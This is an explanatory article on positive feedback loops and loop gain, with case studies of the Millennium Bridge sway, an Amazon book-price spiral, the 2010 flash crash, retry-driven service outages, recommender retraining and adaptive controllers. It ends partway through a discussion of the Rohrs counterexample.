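# Positive feedback loops in engineered systems, recommender systems and machine learning

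## What a feedback loop is and how its strength is measured

A feedback loop is an arrangement in which a system's output affects its later input. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the microphone picks up a voice (the input), an amplifier strengthens the signal, and the loudspeaker plays it into the room (the output). Some of that sound returns to the microphone, passes through the amplifier again and comes out louder, and the sound soon builds into a howl. Similar loops occur in populations, economies, climates, and software that learns from records of how people responded to its earlier suggestions.

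People built feedback devices long before anyone had a theory of them. *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red* (Roe, 2009), a review of feedback analysis for earth scientists, mentions float valves in Greek and Roman water clocks and centrifugal governors in mills from the seventeenth century. Roe credits the abstract idea to Harold Black, an engineer who was trying to cancel distortion in telephone relay systems. Black sketched his answer on a page of the *New York Times* in 1927 while commuting by ferry. He waited more than nine years for his patent, partly because the British patent office wanted to see a working model.

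If the loudspeaker is moved to another building, the system still amplifies the voice, but the loop is open because no sound returns to the microphone. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary for Åström and Murray's textbook on control, calls a system closed loop when its parts connect in a cycle and open loop when something breaks the cycle. Engineers often close a loop on purpose so that the controller can measure the result and adjust. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that an open-loop controller cannot correct an error that appears only after it has started to act.

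Positive feedback reinforces a change, and negative feedback opposes it. Loudspeaker howl is positive feedback because a louder room makes the loudspeaker louder still. A room thermostat provides negative feedback because it cuts the heating when the temperature rises. For longer loops, SERC, a teaching resource at Carleton College, suggests multiplying the signs of the links. Hotter coffee loses heat faster (a plus), and faster heat loss lowers the temperature (a minus), so the loop is negative and the cup drifts towards room temperature. More people have more births (a plus), and more births make more people (a plus), so the loop is positive.

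Calling a feedback loop positive or negative does not mean that its results are good or bad. The Open University's *Positive and negative feedback* warns students that the everyday senses, praise and criticism, have nothing to do with the scientific ones. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) note in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that some writing on algorithmic fairness nevertheless uses "positive" for loops with good results and "negative" for loops with bad ones. Their example is a survey that applies "negative" to a loop in which prison reduces people's access to finance, which makes them more likely to reoffend. By the engineering definition that loop is positive, because it reinforces what started it.

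### Loop gain

The sign of a loop leaves open whether the microphone will howl or merely sound a little boomy. For that one needs the loop's strength. In the description of howling given in *Deep AHS* (2023), a paper on suppressing it with a neural network, the microphone signal at any moment consists of fresh speech and noise plus an amplified copy of its own slightly earlier value. Without the acoustic detail, the recursion is one line:

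x(t+1) = u + g·x(t)

Suppose a loop follows x(t+1) = u + g·x(t), where x(t) is the strength of the signal on round t, u is a steady input from outside, and g is the loop gain, the factor by which each pass through the loop multiplies a small change. A change of d in x changes the next round's signal by g·d, the one after by g²·d, and so on. If the signal starts at zero, it builds up as u(1 + g + g² + …). When g is between −1 and 1, the terms shrink and the sum settles at x = u/(1 − g), found by setting x(t+1) and x(t) to the same value x and solving x = u + g·x.

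With u = 1, the first five rounds go like this:

| Loop gain g | Rounds 1 to 5 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44, 4.10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64, 6.11 | never |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 | 0.67 |
| −1.2 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59 | never |

A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the input and a loop gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Both are positive feedback, but in both cases the signal levels off. At a loop gain of 1.1, each round adds 10% more than the round before, and by round 50 the signal is more than 1,100 times the input. (The formula for the steady state would give −10 here, but the loop has no steady state to reach.) Even if the input is switched off, the signal already in the loop keeps growing by 10% a round. This growth, called runaway, continues until something outside the loop's own rule limits it. In a hearing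 aid with a processing delay of 10 milliseconds, a loop gain of 1.1 would amplify a sound nearly 14,000-fold in one second if nothing intervened.

Positive feedback with a loop gain below 1 amplifies without running away. Roe, who writes f for the loop gain, calls it a common misconception that positive feedback must run away. Pagan and colleagues come close to this view when they write that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems, meaning systems whose response is proportional to their input. The equation above is linear, yet it settles when g = 0.5. Their claim does hold for a pure accumulator, which keeps everything it already has and adds a share of it each round, so its loop gain is above 1 from the start. Most physical systems lose something on each trip around the loop (sound dies away, warm bodies radiate heat), so they run away only if the feedback adds more than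 is lost.

The amplification, 1/(1 − g), rises steeply as g approaches 1. Raising g from 0.50 to 0.55 increases it from 2 to about 2.2, while raising g from 0.90 to 0.95 increases it from 10 to 20, so a small error in estimating g for a strong loop causes a large error in predicting its effect. A strong loop also takes more rounds to approach its final value. The signal passes 90% of that value on the fourth round at g = 0.5 and on the twenty-second at g = 0.9, so someone who watches only the early rounds will underestimate a strong loop.

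When loops share an output, their loop gains add, but their amplifications do not. Roe gives the example of one feedback that would multiply a response by 1.5 on its own and another that would double it. Their loop gains are 1/3 and 1/2, which sum to 5/6, so together they multiply the response by six. Two loops with a gain of 0.6 each would be stable separately but would run away together, because their gains sum to 1.2.

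In acoustics, the strength of a feedback loop can be measured directly. Voit and Doclo (2026), in *In-the-Loop Training of Deep Feedback Cancellation for Hearing Aids*, multiply the hearing aid's gain by the fraction of sound that leaks from its loudspeaker back to its microphone, and require the product to stay below 0 decibels, a factor of 1, at every frequency. A howl has a pitch because some frequency reaches that limit before the others. In their data, the leak at its strongest frequency is between −20 and −10 decibels, roughly a tenth to a third of the signal, so without feedback suppression the aid can amplify sound by a factor of at most about three to ten.

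Software can also reduce the effective loop gain by estimating the returning sound and subtracting it. Voit and Doclo compared two neural networks that do this. One was trained only on recordings from stable loops, and the other was trained inside the running loop, so its errors fed back into its input. On loops that would otherwise have had a gain of 10 to 15 decibels, the network trained on recordings left an average gain of 4.1 decibels (a factor of about 1.6, enough to howl), while the network trained in the loop left −0.7 decibels (about 0.92). On loops with low gain, the network trained on recordings did better, leaving −12.2 decibels against −9.9. Because −0.7 decibels is so close to the 0-decibel threshold for instability, some of the loops in that average were probably still unstable. Still, the comparison shows that good performance on stable loops need not carry over to loops that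 would otherwise be unstable.

### Corrections that overshoot

The bottom row of the table shows negative feedback that never settles. With g = −1.2, each correction is 20% larger than the deviation it responds to, so the signal overshoots its target by more each time. *Physical AI* notes that negative feedback is "not synonymous with stability". In this simple one-step loop, the sign of g determines whether the signal climbs steadily or swings back and forth, and the magnitude of g determines whether the movement dies out.

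Delay can do the same damage even when the correction is a sensible size. Suppose a shower has been running 10 degrees too hot, and at each step the bather turns the tap to remove 80% of the error he feels. If the water responds at once, the error falls from 10 degrees to 2, then to 0.4, and soon becomes negligible. If there is a length of pipe between the tap and the shower head, so that the water he feels left the tap two steps ago, he turns the tap down three times by the same amount before he feels any change. The error at the tap goes 10, 2, −6, −14, −15.6. When the cold water reaches him, he overcorrects the other way, and a few steps later the tap is 21.5 degrees too hot. He follows the same rule in both cases, but with the delay his corrections arrive after the error has reversed, so they push the temperature in the direction it is already going.

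If a disturbance swings back and forth and the correction arrives half a cycle late, the correction reinforces the swing it should oppose. The swing then persists or grows if the loop gain at that frequency is 1 or more. The same delay can be a small part of a slow cycle and half of a fast one, so a controller can handle gradual changes well and still become unstable on quick ones. Timing also matters for the microphone, because returning sound that is out of step with the voice partly cancels it. A hearing aid with a loop gain above 1 may therefore howl, but not necessarily.

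### Ceilings and memory

The power available to the amplifier limits how loud a howl can grow, as the Open University page explains. At such a limit, called saturation, a further rise in input produces no further rise in output. If the loop with g = 1.1 has a ceiling of 100, it reaches the ceiling on round 26 and stays there. A whisper and a shout then produce the same howl, so the output no longer carries information about the input.

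Saturation can also make a correction ineffective. A motor has a maximum force, and once it reaches that limit, a larger command from the controller has no effect. Some controllers add up past errors to remove a persistent one. According to *Physical AI*, such a controller may keep accumulating error while the motor is at its limit and then overshoot badly once the motor can respond again.

Hysteresis is the dependence of a system's state on its history, so that removing a cause does not undo its effect. Many thermostats have it by design. Suppose the heating comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21. If a draught cools the room to 19, the heating starts, and it stays on when someone shuts the window and the room returns to 20. Whether the heating is on at 20 degrees depends on which of the two thresholds the room reached last. Strong positive feedback combined with a ceiling also produces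 hysteresis. In the example above, once the loop is at its ceiling of 100, the output stays at 100 even if the input falls to zero. To end the howl, someone has to bring the loop gain below 1 by turning down the amplifier or moving the microphone. The distinction between removing what started a runaway and weakening the loop that sustains it also applies to a swaying bridge, a falling market or a pair of automatic pricing programs.

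### Where the loop closes in a recommender system

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. On a large video platform, a fast filter first narrows the catalogue to a set of candidates. A model then predicts the user's engagement with each candidate, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. The system ranks the candidates largely by those predictions, shows the top few, and logs what the user does with them. The operator periodically retrains the model on data gathered since the last version went live, then uses the new version to make predictions. Retraining closes the feedback loop because the new model learns from users' responses to items selected using the old model's predictions.

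Pagan and colleagues simulate a stripped-down version with a single item. The system shows the item to a user if it predicts interest above 0.5, records whether the user clicks, adds the result to its data and retrains. They also supply a useful test for whether retraining closes a loop at all: if the new data would have been the same whatever the system had decided to show, then retraining by itself creates no loop, only a system with a memory. (Output can return by other routes, for instance through the click history that the model reads when it makes its next prediction.)

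Loop gain applies in principle to recommender systems too. Suppose a chance run of clicks raises a video's predicted click rate by one percentage point. More people then see the video, some of them click, and the next retraining raises the prediction by another half point. The loop gain is 0.5. If it stays there and the original clicks remain in the data, the prediction eventually rises by two points in total. With a loop gain above 1, the video would keep climbing until it ran out of viewers or space on the screen. Feedback can also correct errors. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, the system starts by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error shrinks almost to zero as accurate clicks come in.

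The gain of a real recommender is much harder to measure than that of a hearing aid, because measuring it requires knowing each user's exposure, the set of items the system actually showed them. Outsiders seldom have this information. *LoopMemGR* (2026), a paper on recommenders with a memory of past behaviour, notes that public datasets of the Amazon type record what people interacted with but omit what they saw and passed over. It reconstructs the missing lists by using a stand-in recommender to generate what it would have shown at each point in a user's history. An item counts as clicked if it matches the user's next recorded interaction and as skipped otherwise. The "skipped" items are therefore guesses, since the user may never have seen them.

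In a simulation, researchers can build the loop themselves and control how much of the output returns to the input. *EchoTrace* (2026), a study of recommenders that use large language models, adds a fraction α of the recommended items to the interaction log, fills the rest of the log with users' real activity from the same period, and retrains the model. At α = 0, no recommendations enter the log, so the loop is open. Raising α returns more of the output to the log, but α is not itself the loop gain, which also depends on how much each retraining changes the model in response to the new entries.

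## Runaway feedback in engineered systems

In a runaway failure, the loop gain rises above 1. Investigators have reconstructed several such failures in enough detail to quantify the feedback, including a swaying footbridge, a price spiral between two booksellers, a stock-market crash and a class of internet outages.

### The London Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later. Up to 100,000 people crossed it on the first day, with as many as 2,000 on the deck at once. The deck swayed from side to side when large groups were crossing, and the sway died down when the crowd thinned or stopped walking. Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith, engineers at Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, explain the loop in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. When some people happen to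 step in time, the deck moves slightly. People adjust their walking to the movement, which pushes the deck further in the direction it is already going, and the larger movement makes them push harder.

Nobody had quantified that push, so Arup ran laboratory tests on moving surfaces and then sent crowds over the bridge itself, starting with 100 people in July 2000. From accelerometer records the engineers worked out the average sideways force per walker:

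F = K·V

Here V is the sideways velocity of the deck and K is a constant. A damper resists movement with a force proportional to velocity. The walkers' force is also proportional to velocity, but it acts with the movement, so each person on the deck cancels a fixed amount of the bridge's damping. The critical number of walkers, N_c, is the number that cancels all of it:

N_c = 8πζfM/K

In this formula, f is the frequency of the sway, M is the mass that takes part in it, and ζ is the damping ratio, which expresses the bridge's damping as a fraction of the smallest amount that would prevent it from swinging. The factor would be 4π for a deck that moved as one piece, but a span moves most in the middle and not at all at its ends, so walkers spread along it are on average half as effective, and it takes twice as many. In the crowd tests, the sway began abruptly at about 165 people.

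*Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* sets out a feedback model in which the net damping falls linearly with the number of people walking, N, and reaches zero at a critical number, N_c. The loop gain is N/N_c. At half the critical number, the deck responds twice as strongly to a steady rhythmic push at its natural frequency as it would with nobody walking, and at 90% it responds ten times as strongly. A sway too small to feel can be doubled and still go unnoticed, so the engineers saw no sign of the effect until the crowd was close to the threshold.

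Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) reported measured damping of only about 1% of critical damping. At that level, the sway of an empty deck shrinks by about 6% per cycle. With 50% more walkers than the critical number, the sway grows by about 3% per cycle instead. The central span takes about two seconds per cycle, so its sway would double every 45 seconds.

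The oscillation stopped growing because people could no longer walk normally. Beyond a certain amplitude, many of them held on to the balustrades and no longer pushed the deck as they had when walking.

Arup considered stiffening the bridge or adding damping. Stiffening would have meant raising the central span's frequency from 0.49 hertz to above 1.3, the highest at which the engineers expected walkers to have this effect. That roughly threefold increase would have needed nine times the stiffness, or more than ten times once the added steel is counted. The engineers chose damping, mainly from 37 viscous dampers, which force a piston through fluid. They designed for two people per square metre, above the opening-day peak of 1.3 to 1.5, and this required damping of over 20% of critical on the central span. The critical number N_c is proportional to the damping ratio ζ, so raising ζ from 1%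 to 20% raises N_c about twentyfold. According to Physics World's *Putting a damper on wobbly bridges* (2017), the bridge stayed closed for almost two years.

The same loop can occur on bridges of other designs. The Auckland Harbour Road Bridge, a conventional box-girder structure, swayed at 0.7 hertz when a crowd of demonstrators walked over it in 1975. *The London Millennium Footbridge*, the engineers' technical paper, lists other examples. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith also warn that a bridge's stability under smaller crowds does not predict how it will behave when the crowd reaches the critical number.

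#### Did people have to fall into step?

The Arup engineers believed that walkers fell into step with the deck because it was more comfortable. Later researchers doubted that the sway depended on walkers falling into step. *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians* models a walker as an inverted pendulum that starts to fall sideways at every step and has to recover its balance. The most effective way to recover is to change where the foot lands, without changing the timing of the steps. When the deck moves, the foot lands in a different place and pushes the deck differently. These pushes can, on average over many steps, add energy to the sway even if everyone keeps to their own pace.

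Site measurements support the doubters, at least for the start of the sway. *Emergence of London Millennium Bridge Instability* (2021) cites an estimate, from what it considers the most definitive study, that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. It also notes that a bridge can sway at several frequencies at once, none of which has to match a walking rate. Arup's own tests also found no lower limit to the frequencies affected. A full left-right cycle takes two steps, so anyone keeping time with the central span would have had to take about one step a second, which is very slow for walking. Falling into step may still have strengthened the sway once it was large.

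The dispute over why people push does not affect the repair, because the measured law F = K·V gives the same critical number of pedestrians either way. It does affect which other bridges look safe. If swaying required people to fall into step, a bridge with a frequency far below walking pace would be in little danger, but people trying to keep their balance could set it swaying too.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

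In April 2011, a researcher in Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* lists the other at $2,198,177.95.

Eisen watched the listings and worked out what the sellers' programs were doing, as he recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each program's output was the other's input, and the gain for one trip round the loop was the product of the two multipliers:

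0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day. Starting from $100, the number of rounds n needed to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 is

n = ln(236,987) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 12.376 / 0.2378 ≈ 52

or a little over seven weeks. For the first 38 of those rounds the price would have stayed below a million dollars. The starting price is an assumption, but the published prices confirm the gain. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) quotes a CNN report that Eisen followed the listings from 8 to 18 April. Ten daily rounds at this gain take bordeebook's first recorded price, $2,198,177.95, to $23.7 million, which is where it peaked on 18 April.

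Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order, adding a markup because it would then have to buy the book from someone else. The loop gain depended on both sellers' multipliers, so neither could have calculated it from its own.

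Neither program had what Eisen calls a "built-in sanity check" to limit the price, and another 52 rounds would have taken it past $5 trillion. A high price normally loses sales, which gives the seller a reason to lower it, but neither program took account of sales, costs or the used copies listed on the same page.

The spiral ended when someone noticed it. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97, 1.27059 times as much. Resetting the price alone would not have fixed the problem for long, because the same two multipliers would have started the climb again the next day. Lowering a multiplier would have reduced the gain, but a gain below 1 would have sent both prices towards zero, because the loop had no outside input to hold them up. Fixed maximum and minimum prices would have been safer, and either seller could have added them without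 knowing what the other was doing.

### The market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index lost roughly 1,000 points in under five minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

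*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes an account of a large mutual-fund company that started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. These contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

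In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, Marron (2010) interprets this as a loop in which selling raised the volume and higher volume made the program sell faster. A short calculation shows that the program could not have run away on its own. If each contract it sold added one contract to the volume, the loop gain would be 0.09, and total volume would settle about 10% higher than without the program. For the gain to reach 1, each contract sold would have to generate about 11 contracts of trading within the next minute.

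During the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, and rapid resale supplied at least part of the increase. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds, accounted for almost 29% of the five million contracts traded that day. Yet Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined holding rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, because they were reselling nearly everything they bought. A program that measured only volume could not distinguish purchases by new buyers from repeated trades of the same contracts.

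Falling prices also led to further falls. Kirilenko and colleagues describe how high-frequency traders, when they detect an imminent price move, take the last few contracts on offer at the current price. The price then moves sooner, volatility rises, the remaining orders run out faster, and the traders act faster still. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini market, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. With so few buyers waiting, each sale moved the price further than it would have that morning. The loop gain therefore changed from minute to minute, whereas the bridge's depended only on how many people were walking. The program also sold without taking price into account, which removed a source of negative feedback, since a human seller would normally slow down as the price dropped.

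At that moment the exchange's automatic safeguard halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover, although more than half of the original order was still unsold. The disorder lasted longer in individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' 2:40 prices.

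#### Disagreement over the official account

The official report treats the mutual-fund order as central to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues agree that a large imbalance of sell orders set off the crash, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the official account of the trigger drew partly on an early version of their paper. They conclude that high-frequency traders worsened the crash without causing it. The traders using the 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency managed their holdings during the fall much as they had on the three previous days. Kirilenko and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers will probably never be able to check these results, which rest on confidential trading records.

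Their figures also suggest that one order does not fully explain the fall. The program sold its 35,000 contracts at an average of about 2,600 a minute. Long-term sellers as a group frequently sold more than 5,000 a minute during the fall, and between 10,000 and 20,000 a minute around its lowest point.

In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond. They found that the large order, combined with an already nervous market, was enough to explain the crash. The US government had accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash with fake sell orders. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that he could have caused it, because his orders were far from the current price, and orders that far away had almost no measurable effect on later prices.

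Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the five-second halt ended the crash. Since the fall began, reports of trades in a large share fund had been reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label those reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because the data looked wrong and returned once they knew why. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and the delay could equally have been a symptom of the frantic trading. The halt and the labelling were so close together that it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which of them mattered.

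Bart Zhou Yueshen and Albert Menkveld emphasize the links between markets. Traders normally keep prices aligned by buying in one market and selling in another. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that this activity broke down before the crash, leaving the mutual-fund company selling into a single isolated market. He estimates that the company lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million as a result, and calls it a victim of the crash. In the abstract of their paper, *The Flash Crash*, he and Menkveld describe the evidence for this mechanism as suggestive.

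These accounts differ over what started and ended the fall. They could all be partly right, since a large order does more damage in a market that has lost its links to other markets. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more use of short trading halts followed by a coordinated reopening, which would interrupt the loop whichever account is correct.

### Retries that keep a service down

When a website doesn't respond, the software on a user's phone usually sends the request again. Retrying works well when a single message was lost, but it can keep an overloaded service from recovering.

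Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and receives 80. Users' software waits two seconds for an answer and, if none comes, tries once more. A fault then stops the server for ten seconds. When it restarts, at least 800 requests are waiting, which is eight seconds of work. The server takes the oldest first, so by the time it answers, the user's software has stopped waiting. Every request now fails and is sent twice, so the server receives 160 requests a second and its backlog grows by 60 every second. Even though the fault is over and the server is working at full capacity, no user gets an answer in time.

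Bronson and colleagues named such cases metastable failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). The failures show hysteresis, because the overload persists after its trigger has gone. In the example, the server cannot recover while 80 new requests arrive every second and each is sent twice. If new requests fell below 50 per second, even the doubled traffic would fit within the server's capacity and the backlog would clear. Between 50 and 100, the service can run normally for years, but it can also stay down after a brief disruption.

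Unlike on the bridge, the size of the disturbance matters here. If the fault had lasted one second, the backlog would have been 80 requests, users would have had their answers within two seconds, and no retries would have followed. The loop gain is zero for small disturbances and becomes large only when waiting times are long enough for users' software to time out. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, accordingly treat vulnerability as a matter of degree. Whether a service tips into failure depends on its existing load and on the trigger's severity and duration.

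Operators deliberately run services in the vulnerable range because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90% of the traffic, the same database can support 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails, the database receives all 3,000 requests a second, ten times its capacity.

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports, and added a case from inside Twitter, to find out how common these failures are. They identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures. In an AWS outage of December 2021, a hidden bug produced a surge of traffic, and retries helped to keep services down for more than nine hours. An outage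 at IBM lasted over three days. The counts are approximate, since many reports gave few details and the researchers had to judge whether a sustaining loop was present. Companies also publish reports mainly on serious outages, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often services become overloaded and recover unnoticed.

The software's settings limit how much retries can multiply traffic. In the example, the limit is two attempts per request, which does not help users because the server is already over capacity by the time traffic reaches that limit. Operators usually restore service by reducing the load. In over 55% of cases they did so directly, by slowing or rejecting requests, and in others they restarted machines to empty their queues. In the example, discarding the backlog would restore service almost at once. Switching off retries would also work, because 80 requests a second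 is within the server's capacity, but recovery would be slower.

Repairing a trigger prevents only one route into the failure, because many triggers lead to the same state. For this reason, Bronson and colleagues, quoted in Brooker (2021), regard "the sustaining feedback loop, rather than the trigger" as the root cause. Engineers often have to find the loop before they can weaken it. Huang and colleagues describe a loop at Twitter that involved no extra requests. A program's routine clearing of unused memory took up so much of an overloaded machine's time that the machine stayed overloaded. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), engineers at a large cloud company report that retries and similar safeguards prevent or contain the vast majority of failures. Removing every loop that these safeguards create would therefore make services less reliable in ordinary conditions. Bronson and colleagues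 consider it an open problem to protect systems against metastable failures that nobody has yet identified.

### What made these loops tractable

Four features helped investigators explain these failures and repair or contain them: a fixed rule, few variables, a measurable or calculable loop gain, and a place to add a limiter. The four cases have these features to different degrees.

| Case | Rule | Main variables | Loop gain | Limiter |
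|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Bridge | Force proportional to deck velocity | Deck velocity, number of walkers | Measured in crowd tests | Dampers |
| Amazon sellers | Two fixed multipliers | Two prices | 1.268 a day, from public listings | Price ceiling (missing) |
| 2010 crash | Known for the selling program, secret for most other traders | Volume, price and waiting orders in several linked markets | Varied within minutes, never measured directly | Trading halt |
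| Retry overload | Waiting times and retry limits set in software | New requests, capacity, backlog | Can be calculated once the loop is known | Rejecting requests, limiting retries |

A test of a feedback loop can help predict its later behavior if the loop's rule stays fixed. Arup could measure K with a crowd in the summer of 2000 and design dampers for crowds in later years because people's response to a moving deck stays much the same. Eisen needed only a few days of prices to predict the next price to five significant digits. His estimate would have quickly become outdated if either seller's program had been revising its multiplier in response to the results.

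An investigator can also tell when an explanation is complete if the system has few variables. Two prices and two multipliers explain the Amazon spiral almost to the dollar. The crash involved thousands of accounts running undisclosed strategies in linked markets, and even with millisecond records, researchers still disagree about what started the recovery.

Operators can use a limiter with less knowledge of the fault than the other repairs require. The exchange stopped trading without knowing why prices were falling, and an operator can reject requests before anyone has found the bug. But a limiter has to act on a quantity that reveals the problem. A price ceiling would have stopped the booksellers' prices from climbing, but a cap on the server's workload would not have helped its users, because the server was already working at its limit and answering too late.

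Engineers give up a fixed rule when they build a controller that adjusts its own settings in operation, as they did for the X-15 rocket plane that crashed in 1967. The loop gain measured before such a controller starts running may differ from its gain an hour later.

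## Controllers that adjust themselves

The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space, and the force its tail surfaces could exert varied with dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) gives the range of that pressure as nearly zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A fixed gain high enough for thin air would overcorrect violently in dense air. Engineers therefore chose adaptive control for one of the three aircraft. An adaptive controller measures how the system responds to its actions and changes its own settings. This adds a second feedback loop, because steering produces the data that the controller uses to adjust how it steers. Models that retrain on the results of their own outputs have the same arrangement.

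### How good control spoils the estimate

Suppose a system follows y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t), where y is the deviation from a target, u is the controller's action and a is a number that the engineers do not know. If a is 1.5, a deviation grows by half at every step unless the controller acts. The controller keeps an estimate of a, written â, and sets u = −â·y. Substituting gives

y(t+1) = (a − â)·y(t)

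The loop gain is a − â. If the estimate is exact, the controller removes any deviation in one step. The loop stays stable as long as the estimate is off by less than 1.

The controller improves â by comparing what happened with what it predicted. Åström's slides *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* use this rule:

â(t+1) = â(t) + γ·y(t)·[y(t+1) − â(t)·y(t) − u(t)] / (α + y(t)²)

The term in square brackets is the prediction error, γ sets the speed of learning, and α keeps the correction small when y is close to zero. With γ and α both at 0.1 and a deviation of 1, the error in the estimate shrinks by about 9% per step, so it halves in about seven steps. With a deviation of 0.01, halving it takes about 7,000 steps. A controller that works well keeps y near zero, which cuts off the information that keeps â accurate.

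Small disturbances can then drive the estimate away from its correct value. Suppose â starts at exactly the right value, 1.5, but a steady push of 0.01 per step is missing from the controller's model. The deviation settles at 0.01 instead of zero. The rule can change only â, so it treats the discrepancy as an error in â and raises it, at first by about 0.0001 per step. After roughly 23,000 steps, â reaches 2.5 and the loop gain reaches −1, the edge of instability. By then the deviation has shrunk from 0.01 to 0.005, so anyone watching the output would think that control was improving.

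Suppose the system then changes slightly, and a falls from 1.5 to 1.3. This would barely affect an accurate controller, whose loop gain would go from 0 to −0.2. The drifted controller's loop gain goes from −1 to −1.2, so it starts to overshoot, and a deviation of 0.01 grows to about 0.23 over 21 steps. Deviations of that size correct the estimate quickly, so â falls and the swings die away. But the correction slows as the swings shrink, and â stops at about 2.1, still far above 1.3. The steady push then raises â again, and the controller is back at the edge of instability after about 7,400 steps.

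Engineers call the slow movement parameter drift and the sudden swings bursting. Åström also considers an unsteady disturbance, sensor noise, which gets into the controller's settings and makes the loop gain fluctuate at random. In his simplest model, the average deviation decays to zero, but the variance grows without limit if the fluctuations are strong enough. Random disturbances to the system itself do less harm than sensor noise because they keep y moving, which gives the controller something to measure.

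The example lacks persistent excitation, meaning inputs that keep varying enough for the data to determine every number the controller has to estimate. To provide it, the sum of y² over any 50 steps, say, would have to stay above a fixed minimum, well above the disturbance's contribution. A large signal that never changes is not enough. Åström works through a case with a = 1.5, a target of 1 and an unmodelled push of 0.9. The output settles exactly on target while the estimate of a settles at 2.4, because at y = 1 the true system is indistinguishable from one with a = 2.4 and no push. The two would differ at y = 2 (3.9 against 4.8), but the controller never takes the output there. With a push above about 0.95, the resting point becomes unstable and the output bursts repeatedly.

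Better tuning does not fully prevent bursting. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) constructs a burst that can affect a wide class of estimators when excitation is insufficient, and uses it to derive a limit on how good their worst-case performance can be.

### Stability proofs and the Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several adaptive controllers stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and the output. Real machines also have fast lags, such as structural flexing or a motor's response time, that designers usually leave out of their models.

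Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They simulated a simple system with a response time of one second and added a much faster, heavily damped component that the controller's model omitted. At 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles a second, the controlled system lagged by half a cycle, so corrections at that frequency reinforced the error. The lag was smaller at 8 radians per second.

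| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, a setting drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Output settles for a long time, a setting drifts, then unstable |

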